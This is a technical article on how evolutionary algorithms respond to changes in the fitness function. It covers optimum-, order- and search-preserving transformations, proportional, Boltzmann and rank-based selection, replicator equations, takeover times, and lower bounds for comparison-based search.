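# Invariance of evolutionary outcomes under changes to the fitness function

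## Fitness, selection and three meanings of "unchanged"

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method modelled on biological evolution. It holds a collection of candidate solutions, scores each of them, and builds new candidates out of the ones that scored well. The score comes from a fitness function, a rule f that gives each candidate x a number f(x), higher being better. (Much of the optimisation literature minimises instead; reversing the sign of f converts one convention into the other.)

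People write fitness functions by hand and often revise them. Some revisions drastically change what evolves, while others provably change nothing. "Unchanged" can mean that the best candidate is still the best, that all candidates still rank in the same order, or that the search runs exactly as before. Proving that one of these holds often doesn't prove that another does.

### The evolutionary loop

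Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, so it can happen in any medium that has all three. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, variation means altering the copy at random, and selection is any rule that decides which candidates get copied. Suppose an engineer wants a stable gait for a legged robot and defines fitness as the distance the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm generates a batch of random controllers, runs each one in simulation, keeps those that went furthest, and makes altered copies of them. Those copies form the next batch, and the process repeats.

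Methods differ in how they implement the steps. One of the simplest is the (1+1)-EA, which holds a single string of n bits. At each step it flips every bit independently with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used method for problems with continuous variables, stores a Gaussian probability distribution instead of a population. It repeatedly draws a batch of candidates from the Gaussian, scores and sorts them, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones (Uchida, Yamaguchi and Shirakawa, 2024, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality*).

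Since then, large language models have taken over the variation step in many systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a task with an executable evaluator, a population of programs, one or more language models that rewrite those programs, and a procedure for choosing which programs feed the next round. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026), the model also designs and runs experiments on a program between evaluations. The prompt now specifies part of the goal, but selection still depends on a score.

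### Changing the fitness function

A transformation of fitness replaces the function f with another function f′ and keeps the rest of the method the same, including the possible candidates, the variation and the selection rule. The simplest transformations apply some function g to every score, so that f′(x) = g(f(x)) and the new score depends only on the old one. Examples are doubling every score, adding ten to it, or cubing it.

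Many edits are not like that. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall rigid towers, which had a high centre of gravity without moving. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot high into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold without a jump. No function g turns Krcah's first measure into his second, because two creatures with equal scores on the first can have very different scores on the second.

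Changing only the test data also changes the fitness function. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved against the public tests from a set of programming contests and rescored them on the private tests the organisers use for judging. Two of the four evolutionary frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points while its public score rose. The two test sets nominally measure the same skill, but they rank some programs differently.

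Fitness functions that add up several terms can also have fitness-balance fragility, the tendency of the winning candidate to change when the terms' relative weights or scales change slightly. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a system that evolves document-search algorithms with the fitness 0.8 × average recall + 0.2 × average nDCG. Recall is the share of relevant documents found, and nDCG measures how near the top of the list they appear. Someone who specifies a goal through fitness has to pick numbers like 0.8 and 0.2 without a strong reason for their exact values, and so wants to know which edits are harmless and which would replace the intended goal with a different one.

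### Three candidates, three kinds of preservation

Take three candidates, A, B and C, with scores 3, 2 and 1, and two ways of changing those scores.

| Fitness | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Cubed | 27 | 8 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Rearranged | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |

An *optimum-preserving* change keeps the same best candidate, or the same set of joint best candidates. Both changes in the table do this, since A remains the best candidate. An *order-preserving* change keeps the whole ranking, including ties. Cubing does this, but the rearrangement does not, because it swaps B and C. Under a *search-preserving* change, a given method visits the same candidates when it uses the same random numbers. The random numbers must be the same because two runs of a randomised method usually differ even when the fitness function is identical. If the two runs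 match for every possible sequence of random numbers, the probability of each outcome is also unchanged.

Preserving the optimum is often not enough, as the rearranged scores show. Suppose that variation can turn C into B and B into A, but can't turn C into A in one step, and that the search accepts a new candidate only if it scores at least as well as the current one. Starting from C under the original scores, the search moves to B (from 1 to 2) and then to A (from 2 to 3). Under the rearranged scores, the step from C to B lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the search always rejects it and never reaches A, even though A is still the best candidate.

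Theorists of evolutionary algorithms have a standard test problem with the same shape. OneMax scores a string of n bits by its number of ones, so the all-ones string is best. The Jump function keeps that optimum but gives low scores to the strings closest to it. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) uses a version in which a string with m ones scores m + k if m is at most n − k or equal to n, and n − m otherwise. With ten bits and k = 3, a string with seven ones scores 10, one with eight scores 2, one with nine scores 1, and one with ten scores 13. From seven ones to nine, each additional one lowers the score. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) notes that even a run that starts in this valley of low scores tends to move back towards the false peak at its edge.

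The (1+1)-EA, once it sits on the false peak, can only escape by flipping the k missing bits all at once and leaving the others alone. The probability of that is

P = (1/n)^k · (1 − 1/n)^(n−k).

For k = 3, this is about 1 in 2,100 when n = 10 and about 1 in 2.7 million when n = 100. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) quotes a formula that gives an average of roughly 1,070 steps for the entire search on plain OneMax with 100 bits. So a simple method can take over two thousand times as long to find the optimum of one fitness function as that of another, even when the optimum is the same. If the search is limited to 100,000 evaluations, for example, it will nearly always succeed on one and fail on the other.

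### How the three relate

Preserving the order preserves the optimum. If x* scores at least as high as every other candidate under f, and f′ ranks all candidates in the same way, then x* also does so under f′. Without the clause about ties, a change could break a tie for first place and so shrink the set of best candidates. A change can preserve the optimum without preserving the order, as the scores 3, 1, 2 show.

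Order-preserving changes are exactly the strictly increasing transformations, those of the form g(f(x)) where g gives a larger output for a larger input. Such a g preserves order because it cannot reverse a comparison or create or break a tie. Conversely, suppose f′ ranks the candidates as f does, and let g send each score f(x) to f′(x). Candidates with equal scores under f have equal scores under f′, so g gives one output per input. A higher score under f also goes with a higher score under f′, so g is strictly increasing on the scores that occur. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) sorts fitness functions into classes along these lines, allowing exceptions on a negligible set of candidates, and treats all members of a class as the same problem for a rank-based method.

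A similar invariance holds when a problem has several objectives that are kept separate. The solution is a Pareto set, the candidates that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that this set stays the same when each objective goes through its own strictly increasing transformation. The result does not extend to a weighted sum of the objectives, where cubing only one term can change which candidate wins.

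Search preservation differs in that it depends on the search method as well as the change of fitness. Random search, for example, draws candidates from a fixed distribution regardless of their scores. It therefore visits the same candidates under any change of fitness, even one that reverses their ranking, so every change is search-preserving for it.

A search can visit the same candidates under two fitness functions and still return different answers, because it normally reports the best candidate it has visited, and "best" depends on the fitness. If random search draws only B and C before its budget runs out, it returns B under the original scores and C under the rearranged ones. If the path is the same, an order-preserving change ensures that the answer is too, provided the method settles ties by a fixed rule.

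For methods that do use fitness, whether an order-preserving change is also search-preserving depends on how they use the fitness values. Comparison-based methods use them only to see which of two candidates is better or whether they tie. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search*, prove for a broad class of these methods that a run on f and a run on g(f) are identical at every step if g is strictly increasing. The proof is by induction. Both runs start in the same state with the same random numbers, so they generate the same first batch of candidates. The batch has the same ranking under f and g(f), and the next state depends only on the current state, the random numbers and that ranking, so both runs move to the same next state. The same argument applies to every later batch. Only ties could make the runs diverge, and Auger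 and Hansen prevent this by ranking tied candidates in the order they were drawn.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) treats this kind of invariance as a design principle and uses the same cubing example. It makes no difference to its methods whether the target is f or f³, but it can make a great deal of difference to others. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) points out that two established optimisers, BFGS and NEWUOA, are not comparison-based. BFGS estimates slopes numerically and NEWUOA fits a quadratic surface to the scores, and cubing distorts both slopes and surfaces but preserves every comparison.

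The implication can also fail in the opposite direction, because a change can move the optimum without affecting the search, even when the method uses fitness. Weise and colleagues study a version of the (1+1)-EA that counts how often each score has appeared and keeps whichever of the two strings has the rarer score. They prove that, because this method uses only whether scores are equal, it visits the same candidates under any one-to-one change of the scores, including changes that completely scramble their order. One of their examples is the Trap function, which is OneMax except that the all-zeros string becomes the best instead of the worst. This moves the optimum to the opposite end of the space, but the method visits the same sequence of strings. In a further test, they replaced the scores with MD5 checksums, which look like random numbers, and all 3,333 runs on each problem reproduced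 the original runs step for step. In practice, the method must still keep track of the best original score it has found to determine which string to return.

### States, policies and returns

Many evolved or trained candidates, like the robot controller above, act over time, and reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing them. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the usual formal setting. At each step, an agent is in a state s, a description of its current situation, and takes an action a. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The agent also receives a reward, a number that depends on s and a in the MIT notes and may also depend on s′ in the theory of reward shaping. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

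The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step, after two rewards of zero, contributes 8.1 to the return. Both the transitions and the policy can be random, so researchers usually compare policies by their expected return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

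If the candidates are policies and fitness is expected return, one can change the fitness function by changing the reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to the reward keep the optimal policy optimal. Preserving the optimum does not by itself determine how the remaining policies rank or how soon a search will find the best one.

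## How common selection rules respond to rescaled fitness

A selection rule turns the fitness scores of the current population into probabilities of becoming a parent. A change to the fitness function is search-preserving if it leaves those probabilities the same in every possible population and no other part of the method uses the scores. One can find which changes don't affect a rule's probabilities by substituting the new fitness into its formula and seeing what cancels.

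### Six selection rules

Suppose the population has n candidates with scores f₁ to fₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability that candidate i becomes the next parent. *Proportional selection*, the classic rule of genetic algorithms, makes this probability equal to the candidate's share of the total score:

pᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ).

Programmers often picture fitness-proportionate selection as a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slot whose width is proportional to its score. The scores must be zero or positive, because a slot can't have negative width.

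*Boltzmann selection* borrows a formula from statistical physics and applies the exponential function first:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / (exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T)).

The user chooses the temperature T, a positive number. A high temperature gives all candidates nearly equal chances of being selected, and a low one gives almost all the probability to the best.

A third family of rules uses *standardised scores*, zᵢ = (fᵢ − m)/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the population's scores. In one common version, pᵢ = (1 + zᵢ/2)/n, so a candidate one standard deviation above the mean has one and a half times the average chance of selection. Candidates more than two standard deviations below the mean would get a negative probability, which implementations replace with zero or a small positive number before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

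The other three rules need only each candidate's rank r, counted from 1 for the best to n for the worst. *Linear ranking* lowers the probability by the same amount from each rank to the next:

p = c/n − (c − 1)(2r − 1)/n².

Here c is a number between 1 and 2 that sets the selection pressure. With c = 1, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and with c = 2, the best candidate in a large population has about twice the average chance.

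*Tournament selection* draws s candidates at random, with repeats allowed, and makes the best of them the parent. A candidate of rank r wins if all s draws have rank r or worse, but not all of them are strictly worse, so

p = ((n − r + 1)/n)^s − ((n − r)/n)^s.

*Truncation selection* gives the best k candidates a probability of 1/k each and the rest zero.

### Adding, doubling and cubing

The table applies these formulas to candidates C, B and A from the previous section, whose scores are 1, 2 and 3. Each cell gives their probabilities in that order, rounded to two decimals. The settings are T = 1, c = 2, s = 2 and k = 2.

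| Rule | Scores 1, 2, 3 | Add 100 | Double | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.22, 0.75 |
| Boltzmann | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Standardised scores | 0.13, 0.33, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.54 | 0.17, 0.27, 0.56 |
| Linear ranking | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 |
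| Tournament | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 |
| Truncation | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 |

Proportional selection depends on the ratios between scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. Adding 100 to every score keeps the gap between A and C the same but changes their ratio from 3:1 to 103:101, which makes selection close to a random draw. Subtracting a constant strengthens selection. If everyone loses one point, C scores zero and never reproduces, and A's probability rises to 0.67. Whoever chooses the scale's zero point therefore also sets the selection pressure, perhaps without noticing. In practice, reward shaping can cause such a shift by adding the same amount to every policy's return.

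Boltzmann selection depends on the differences between scores. Since exp((f + b)/T) equals exp(b/T) · exp(f/T), adding b to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. De la Maza and Tidor (1991) claimed this as one of the rule's advantages in *Boltzmann Weighted Selection Improves Performance of Genetic Algorithms*. They also noted that doubling the scores changes nothing as long as T doubles too, because T has the same units as the fitness. If T stays at 1, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, and A's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres without changing T has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100. One remedy is to set T to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the population's scores, so that it scales with them.

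Standardising removes the shift and the scale. If every score f becomes a·f + b with a positive, the mean becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation a·σ, so each zᵢ is unchanged. But cubing changes the relative spacing of the scores. B's score of 2 was average, but its cubed score of 8 is well below the new average of 12, so B loses probability to both of the others.

The last three rows are constant because those rules use only ranks, which strictly increasing transformations preserve. The next section proves the converse, that a rule unaffected by every such transformation can depend only on fitness comparisons.

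### The same algebra in natural selection

Two standard models of natural selection have the same two kinds of invariance. In both, pᵢ is now the share of the population that belongs to type i, and f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by those shares. The first model has separate generations, and fᵢ is the average number of offspring of type i. The discrete replicator equation gives the shares in the next generation:

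pᵢ′ = pᵢ · fᵢ / f̄.

If a bad winter kills half of all offspring regardless of type, every fᵢ and f̄ halve, so the winter does not affect the next generation's shares. If every type gets 100 extra offspring, every fᵢ/f̄ is close to 1 and the shares barely change. Starting from equal shares and fitness values of 1, 2 and 3, one generation gives shares of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, as in the first row of the table.

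In the second model, births and deaths happen continuously, and fᵢ is the growth rate of type i. The continuous replicator equation gives the rate at which each share changes:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄).

A constant added to every growth rate also raises the average by that constant, so the difference in brackets stays the same. Multiplying every growth rate by a multiplies all the rates of change by a. The population then passes through the same sequence of shares, only a times as fast. Solving the equation shows how close this is to Boltzmann selection:

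pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) · exp(fᵢt) / (p₁(0) · exp(f₁t) + … + pₙ(0) · exp(fₙt)).

If all types start with equal shares, the continuous-time replicator equation gives the Boltzmann formula with T = 1/t, where t is the elapsed time. Fitness values of 1, 2 and 3 lead to shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 after one unit of time. Doubling the fitness values produces the same shares in half the time.

The two models are unaffected by different changes to fitness because they measure it in different units. A growth rate corresponds to the logarithm of an offspring number, so multiplying every offspring number by a constant adds a constant to every growth rate. Both results also assume that selection acts alone. If mutation also occurs at a fixed rate, doubling the growth rates strengthens selection but not mutation, which shifts the balance between them.

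### Boltzmann against proportional selection

De la Maza and Tidor tested whether the choice between the two formulas matters in an actual search. They ran two genetic algorithms (evolutionary algorithms that also recombine parts of two parents) that differed only in their selection rule.

The first problem came from molecular biology. The computer generated ten strings of letters that stood for amino acids, sorted them at random into positive and negative classes, and inserted the same short pattern into every positive string. A candidate was a guess at the pattern and could contain "don't care" symbols. Its score measured how much better it matched the positive strings than the negative ones, with one point for a correct letter and half a point for a "don't care". A run ended when a candidate matched all the positive strings perfectly and none of the negative ones.

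| Pattern length | Runs | Boltzmann, mean generations | Proportional, mean generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 44 | 12.0 | 25.8 |
| 8 | 36 | 16.9 | 34.2 |

Boltzmann selection was faster at every length, by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because De la Maza and Tidor tuned Boltzmann selection but not proportional selection, whose pressure they could have raised by subtracting a constant from the scores. They chose the starting temperature of 4 after trying ten values on the four-letter version of the same problem, with eight runs for each. When the temperature was too high, the search was nearly random, and when it was too low, the population clustered around the best of the initial guesses. However, the same temperature schedule also worked on the longer patterns, where Boltzmann selection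 had a larger advantage.

The schedule kept the temperature constant for ten generations and then lowered it steadily to 0.5 over the next thirty. Many runs finished before the cooling began, so cooling can't account for all the gain.

The second problem was a curve with five peaks of decreasing height between 0 and 1, with valleys that go down to zero. De la Maza and Tidor placed all 100 candidates around the middle peak. After 50 generations of proportional selection, every candidate was still there. After 50 generations of Boltzmann selection, the population had spread over the second-highest peak and one candidate had reached the highest. By generation 90, nearly the whole population was on the highest peak. They showed snapshots of the populations for this problem but gave no average time to convergence.

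The formulas may explain the difference. Under proportional selection, a candidate that lands on a valley floor scores zero and has no offspring. Under Boltzmann selection with a temperature of 4, it still has exp(−1/4), or 78%, of the offspring of a candidate with the top score of 1, so a lineage can cross the valley.

They also worked out, generation by generation, which temperature would make Boltzmann selection behave most like the proportional rule. In the two runs they plotted, this effective temperature rose as the search went on. That is the reverse of what one would normally want, which is to explore widely at first and concentrate on the best regions later. A short approximation shows why it happens. When the scores lie close to their mean m,

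fᵢ/m = 1 + (fᵢ − m)/m ≈ exp((fᵢ − m)/m),

so proportional selection acts like Boltzmann selection with a temperature of about m. As the population improves, m rises and the pressure fades, just as it does when someone adds 100 to every score.

De la Maza and Tidor called for tests on a broader range of problems. They also mentioned an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Darrell Whitley, in which exponential selection had made populations converge too early, and suggested that their own results differed because they used a reasonable temperature schedule. Shifts in fitness did not affect the rule, but its users still had to choose T well.

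### Takeover times

The same year, Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated each selection rule's takeover time without mutation or recombination. Takeover time is the number of generations it takes for a single copy of the best candidate to grow to n − 1 copies in a population of n.

Proportional selection follows the discrete replicator equation, and repeating it for t generations raises each score to the power t:

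pᵢ(t) = fᵢᵗ · pᵢ(0) / (f₁ᵗ · p₁(0) + … + fₙᵗ · pₙ(0)).

In one of their examples, there are 200 candidates of two types, and the better type scores 1.5 times as much as the other. By this formula, one copy of the better type takes over in about 26 generations. If the scores are 3 and 2, adding 100 to both reduces the ratio to 103 to 102 and raises the estimate to about 1,085 generations.

Takeover time also depends on the shape of the fitness function. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, takeover takes about n ln n generations, because the best candidate soon has only near-equals left to displace. Raising every score to the power c divides this time by roughly c. Scores of exp(cx), with x spread evenly, also give (n ln n)/c. This is Boltzmann selection on x at temperature 1/c, so doubling the temperature doubles the takeover time.

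For linear ranking, the next share of the best candidate depends only on its present share P:

P′ = cP − (c − 1)P².

With c = 2, the share of the rest of the population, 1 − P, is squared each generation. A share of 0.5 falls to 0.25 and then to about 0.06, whatever the scores are.

A tournament between two candidates leads to the same equation. Goldberg and Deb considered a version in which the better of the two wins with probability q. Both contestants are copies of the best candidate with probability P², and exactly one is with probability 2P(1 − P). The expected share in the next generation is therefore

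P′ = P² + q · 2P(1 − P) = 2qP − (2q − 1)P²,

which is linear ranking with c = 2q. This explains why two rows of the first table are identical, since the better contestant there always wins (q = 1). Blickle and Thiele (1995) also proved that the two rules give the same expected distribution of fitness. The equality holds only on average, because individual tournaments add chance variation of their own, and a run with one rule won't generally retrace a run with the other.

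The next table gives Goldberg and Deb's formulas and the values for a population of 256.

| Selection rule | Takeover time in generations | For n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, evenly spread scores | n ln n − 1 | 1,419 |
| Proportional, the same scores cubed | (n ln n − 1)/3 | 473 |
| Linear ranking with c = 2, or tournaments of two | log₂ n + log₂(ln n) | 10.5 |
| Tournaments of eight | (ln n + ln ln n)/ln 8 | 3.5 |

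Cubing the scores cuts takeover time by two thirds under proportional selection and has no effect under the other rules. Takeover times under those other rules still differ by a factor of three, depending on tournament size. A shorter takeover time is not necessarily better, because it measures how fast copies of an existing candidate spread. Goldberg and Deb warned that finding the best candidate can take far longer.

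### How to weight the ranks

In a 1989 paper subtitled "Why Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best", Whitley argued that parents should be chosen by rank because this holds the selection pressure more constant during a run. Under proportional selection, the pressure depends on the scale of the scores and on how far the population has already improved. His algorithm, GENITOR, picks parents by linear ranking and produces one offspring at a time, which replaces the worst member of the population.

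Goldberg and Deb agreed that ranking gives an even, controllable pressure, but thought GENITOR's was very high. Replacing the worst member is itself a form of selection. Even if parents are picked at random, it initially multiplies the copies of the best candidate by about 2.7 for every n offspring. Ranking with c = 2 raises the factor to about 7.4, compared with 2 for a standard genetic algorithm with the same ranking. They thought this pressure alone could explain Whitley's good results, and that any other rule with the same growth should match them, but they didn't run that experiment. The drawback is premature convergence, in which copies of one candidate fill the population before the search has found anything better. They suspected that this was why Whitley had turned to large and multiple populations.

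In response to Whitley, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, kept the ranks but reversed the weights, so that worse candidates reproduce more often. Their algorithm, the (μ+1) EA, holds μ strings of n bits. At each step it picks a parent, alters a copy in the same way as the (1+1)-EA, adds the copy to the population and removes the worst string.

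Their main test function is TwoMax, which scores an n-bit string by how far its number of ones is from n/2. With 100 bits, a string with 60 ones and a string with 40 ones both score 10. The all-ones and all-zeros strings are both optimal, and the task is to find both. TwoMax stands in for problems where several directions look equally promising but only one leads to the true optimum.

Picking parents uniformly at random fails at this task. Corus and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, every string in the population ends up on the same side, with mostly ones or mostly zeros. This holds for any population size that grows with n but no faster than some fixed power of it. One of the random initial strings has a number of ones clearly further from n/2 than all the others, and its descendants fill the population before the other strings can catch up. By then, a mutation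 to the other side would have to flip a great many bits at once and still produce a good score. The expected wait for such a mutation is nearly exponential in √n.

Always picking the worst string as the parent finds both optima, provided the population size μ is somewhat larger than n. The algorithm breaks ties at random, both when it picks the parent and when it picks the worst string to remove, so the side with mostly ones is as likely to gain a member from the other side as to lose one to it. The difference in size between the two sides therefore follows a fair random walk that starts near zero. The walk needs about μ² such exchanges to wipe out one side, and both optima appear long before that.

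Both versions of the algorithm use the scores only to compare strings, so strictly increasing transformations of fitness don't affect either one. Invariance is therefore no reason to prefer one version over the other, even though one is fast and the other is too slow to be practical on large instances of the same function. Someone who adopts ranking to avoid depending on the scale of the scores still has to choose the weights.

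Corus and colleagues don't recommend the worst-parent rule for general use because, if the worst string is at a local optimum, the algorithm keeps picking it until it escapes, which may take a very long time. On a version of TwoMax with one slope cut short, this rule found both peaks in at most about half of the runs. They prefer small inverse tournaments, which draw a few strings at random and make the least fit the parent. With 200 bits and 1,000 runs per setting, inverse tournaments of three did about as well as or better than the worst-parent rule on TwoMax, and they also coped with the shortened slope. Ordinary tournaments, which pick the fittest string drawn, did worse than random choice.

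TwoMax alone is weak evidence for the inverse rule, because restarting the (1+1)-EA a few times also finds both optima. Corus and colleagues therefore added functions on which restarts fail and two standard problems, MaxSat (satisfying as many logical conditions as possible) and the multidimensional knapsack problem. Inverse selection found better solutions than uniform selection on both standard problems, but on MaxSat, independent runs without a shared population did even better.

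The case for weaker selection also depends on the removal step, which always keeps the best candidates whether or not they reproduce. Many genetic algorithms replace the whole population each generation, so a good candidate can survive only through its offspring. For those algorithms, Corus and colleagues cite a proof that too little selection pressure leads to exponential running times on every function with a single optimum.

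## Why full invariance means using only comparisons, and what that costs

Strictly increasing transformations of fitness don't affect selection rules that use only ranks. Conversely, a method that no such transformation can affect must be comparison-based. It can't use the sizes of the differences between scores, which limits how fast it can search.

### The equivalence and its proof

Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud (2007), in *Comparison-based algorithms are robust and randomized algorithms are anytime*, describe a search method as a rule that takes the candidates visited so far and their scores, and returns the next candidate. For a randomised method, the random numbers are part of the input. The claim is that a rule uses the scores only to compare candidates exactly when, for every strictly increasing function g, replacing the scores y₁, …, yₙ with g(y₁), …, g(yₙ) never changes its output.

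One direction is immediate, because a strictly increasing g preserves every comparison.

For the other direction, suppose that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores never changes the rule's output. Take two lists of scores for the same candidates, with the same order and the same ties, such as 5, 2, 9, 2 and 40, 10, 41, 10. Plotting each candidate's first score against its second gives the points (2, 10), (5, 40) and (9, 41). Joining these points with straight lines and continuing with slope 1 at both ends gives the graph of a function g. This function is strictly increasing because a higher score in the first list always corresponds to a higher score in the second. Since g turns the first list into the second, the rule gives the same output for both by assumption. The same construction works for any two lists with the same order and ties, so the output can depend only on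 the order and ties.

Over a whole run, the same g must apply to every score seen so far, not just those of the current generation. Suppose the first generation scores 1 and 2 under both of two fitness functions, and the second scores 3 and 4 under one but −1 and 0 under the other. Each generation has the same ranking under both functions, but no increasing g sends 2 to 2 and 3 to −1. A fully invariant method can therefore respond differently to these two histories, as methods that compare offspring with their parents do.

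Suppose that a run on f visits x₁, …, xₙ and that another function f′ ranks these n candidates in the same way. We can then build g from all n pairs of scores, so that g(f(xᵢ)) = f′(xᵢ) for every i. By invariance, the run on g(f) is identical to the run on f. Since f′ and g(f) give these n candidates the same scores, the run on f′ visits the same candidates up to candidate n + 1. The runs on f and f′ can therefore differ only after they visit a candidate that the two functions rank differently, no matter how much the functions differ elsewhere.

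Weaker forms of invariance let a method use more than comparisons. A method that only has to be invariant under positive affine transformations can also use ratios such as (f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₃), which stay the same when every f becomes a·f + b with a > 0.

### How much a ranking can convey

Ten different scores can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so a full ranking conveys at most log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. Allowing ties raises the maximum to 26.6 bits. If a method is given only the set of the five best candidates, there are 252 possibilities, or about 8 bits. If it is also given the order of those five, there are 30,240, or 14.9 bits.

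The actual amount of information is often much smaller, because a class of fitness functions may not be able to produce every order. Suppose the candidates lie on a line and fitness is −(x − x*)², where x* is the unknown optimum. The better of two candidates is the one closer to x*, so a comparison only shows on which side of their midpoint x* lies. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, whose midpoints cut the line into at most 46 pieces. Without ties, at most 46 of the 3.6 million orders can occur, so the order carries at most about 5.5 bits.

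### Speed limits from counting

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, use such counts to limit how fast a comparison-based method can find an optimum. Fix the method's random numbers and ignore ties. After n comparisons, it can have received at most 2ⁿ different sequences of answers, so it can make at most 2ⁿ different final guesses. Suppose the optimum is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that a guess succeeds if it is within ε of the optimum in every coordinate. Each guess covers a volume of at most (2ε)^d, so the probability of success is at most 2ⁿ(2ε)^d. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the method needs

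n ≥ d · log₂(1/(2ε)) + log₂(1 − δ).

With ten variables and ε = 0.001, guaranteeing success takes at least 90 comparisons, and with 100 variables it takes at least 897. Accepting a 50% chance of failure saves only one comparison. Halving ε adds one comparison per variable, so the average comparison can reduce the error by at most about 7% for ten variables and 0.7% for 100.

The bound requires that every function in the class has a single optimum, that this optimum could be anywhere in the cube, and that each step gives the method one of finitely many answers. It holds even for easy functions, such as when the user knows that fitness is minus the squared distance to some unknown point. It does not cover methods that use the scores themselves or their gradients, since a real number can carry any amount of information.

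No argument of this kind can give a much stronger limit, because a method can reach this one on some functions. If fitness is minus the sum of the distances |xᵢ − xᵢ*|, one can compare two candidates that differ only in one coordinate, with values at opposite ends of its possible range. The fitter candidate's end is in the half that contains the optimum, so d comparisons halve the range of every coordinate.

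Evaluating a candidate, for example by simulating a robot, usually takes far longer than comparing two scores, so Teytaud and Gelly also count evaluations. If a method evaluates λ new candidates per generation and uses only which of them were selected, each generation has at most 2^λ possible outcomes, so each evaluation provides at most one bit. Halving the error then takes at least about d evaluations, and a larger population doesn't reduce that number.

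A full ranking can convey more, because the nth candidate can take any of n places among those seen so far. Teytaud and Gelly construct a class of functions for which ranking the d + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) shows which of (d + 1)! equal pieces contains the optimum. With ten variables, 11 evaluations shrink the region containing the optimum by a factor of about 40 million, whereas learning only which corners were selected could shrink it by a factor of at most 2,048. They also construct an example in which the error falls faster and faster with each evaluation, but only by artificially encoding the location of the optimum in the rankings.

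Fournier and Teytaud (2011) tightened the limits for evolution strategies in *Lower bounds for comparison based evolution strategies using VC-dimension and sign patterns* by taking into account that simple functions can't produce every outcome, as in the example with the midpoints. They assumed that the sets of candidates scoring above a threshold have a finite VC-dimension V, which is the largest number of points that the sets can separate in every possible way. The number of possible selections from λ candidates then grows at most roughly like λ^V, which for large λ is far smaller than 2^λ, so each further candidate in a very large population adds little information. When fitness depends only on distance from the optimum, the sets are balls and V is d + 1.

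### Comparisons that can be wrong

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove lower bounds for comparisons that sometimes give the wrong answer. Converted to maximisation, their functions have a single smooth peak whose curvature stays between two positive limits. A comparison of x and y is correct with probability at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)}.

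If κ = 1, this guarantee is the same for close and distant scores. Comparing two scores with independent Gaussian noise corresponds to κ = 2, where a near-tie is almost a coin toss. After T comparisons in d dimensions, the expected shortfall from the best fitness on the worst function in the class is at least a constant times

exp(−cT/d) if κ = 1, and (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) if κ > 1.

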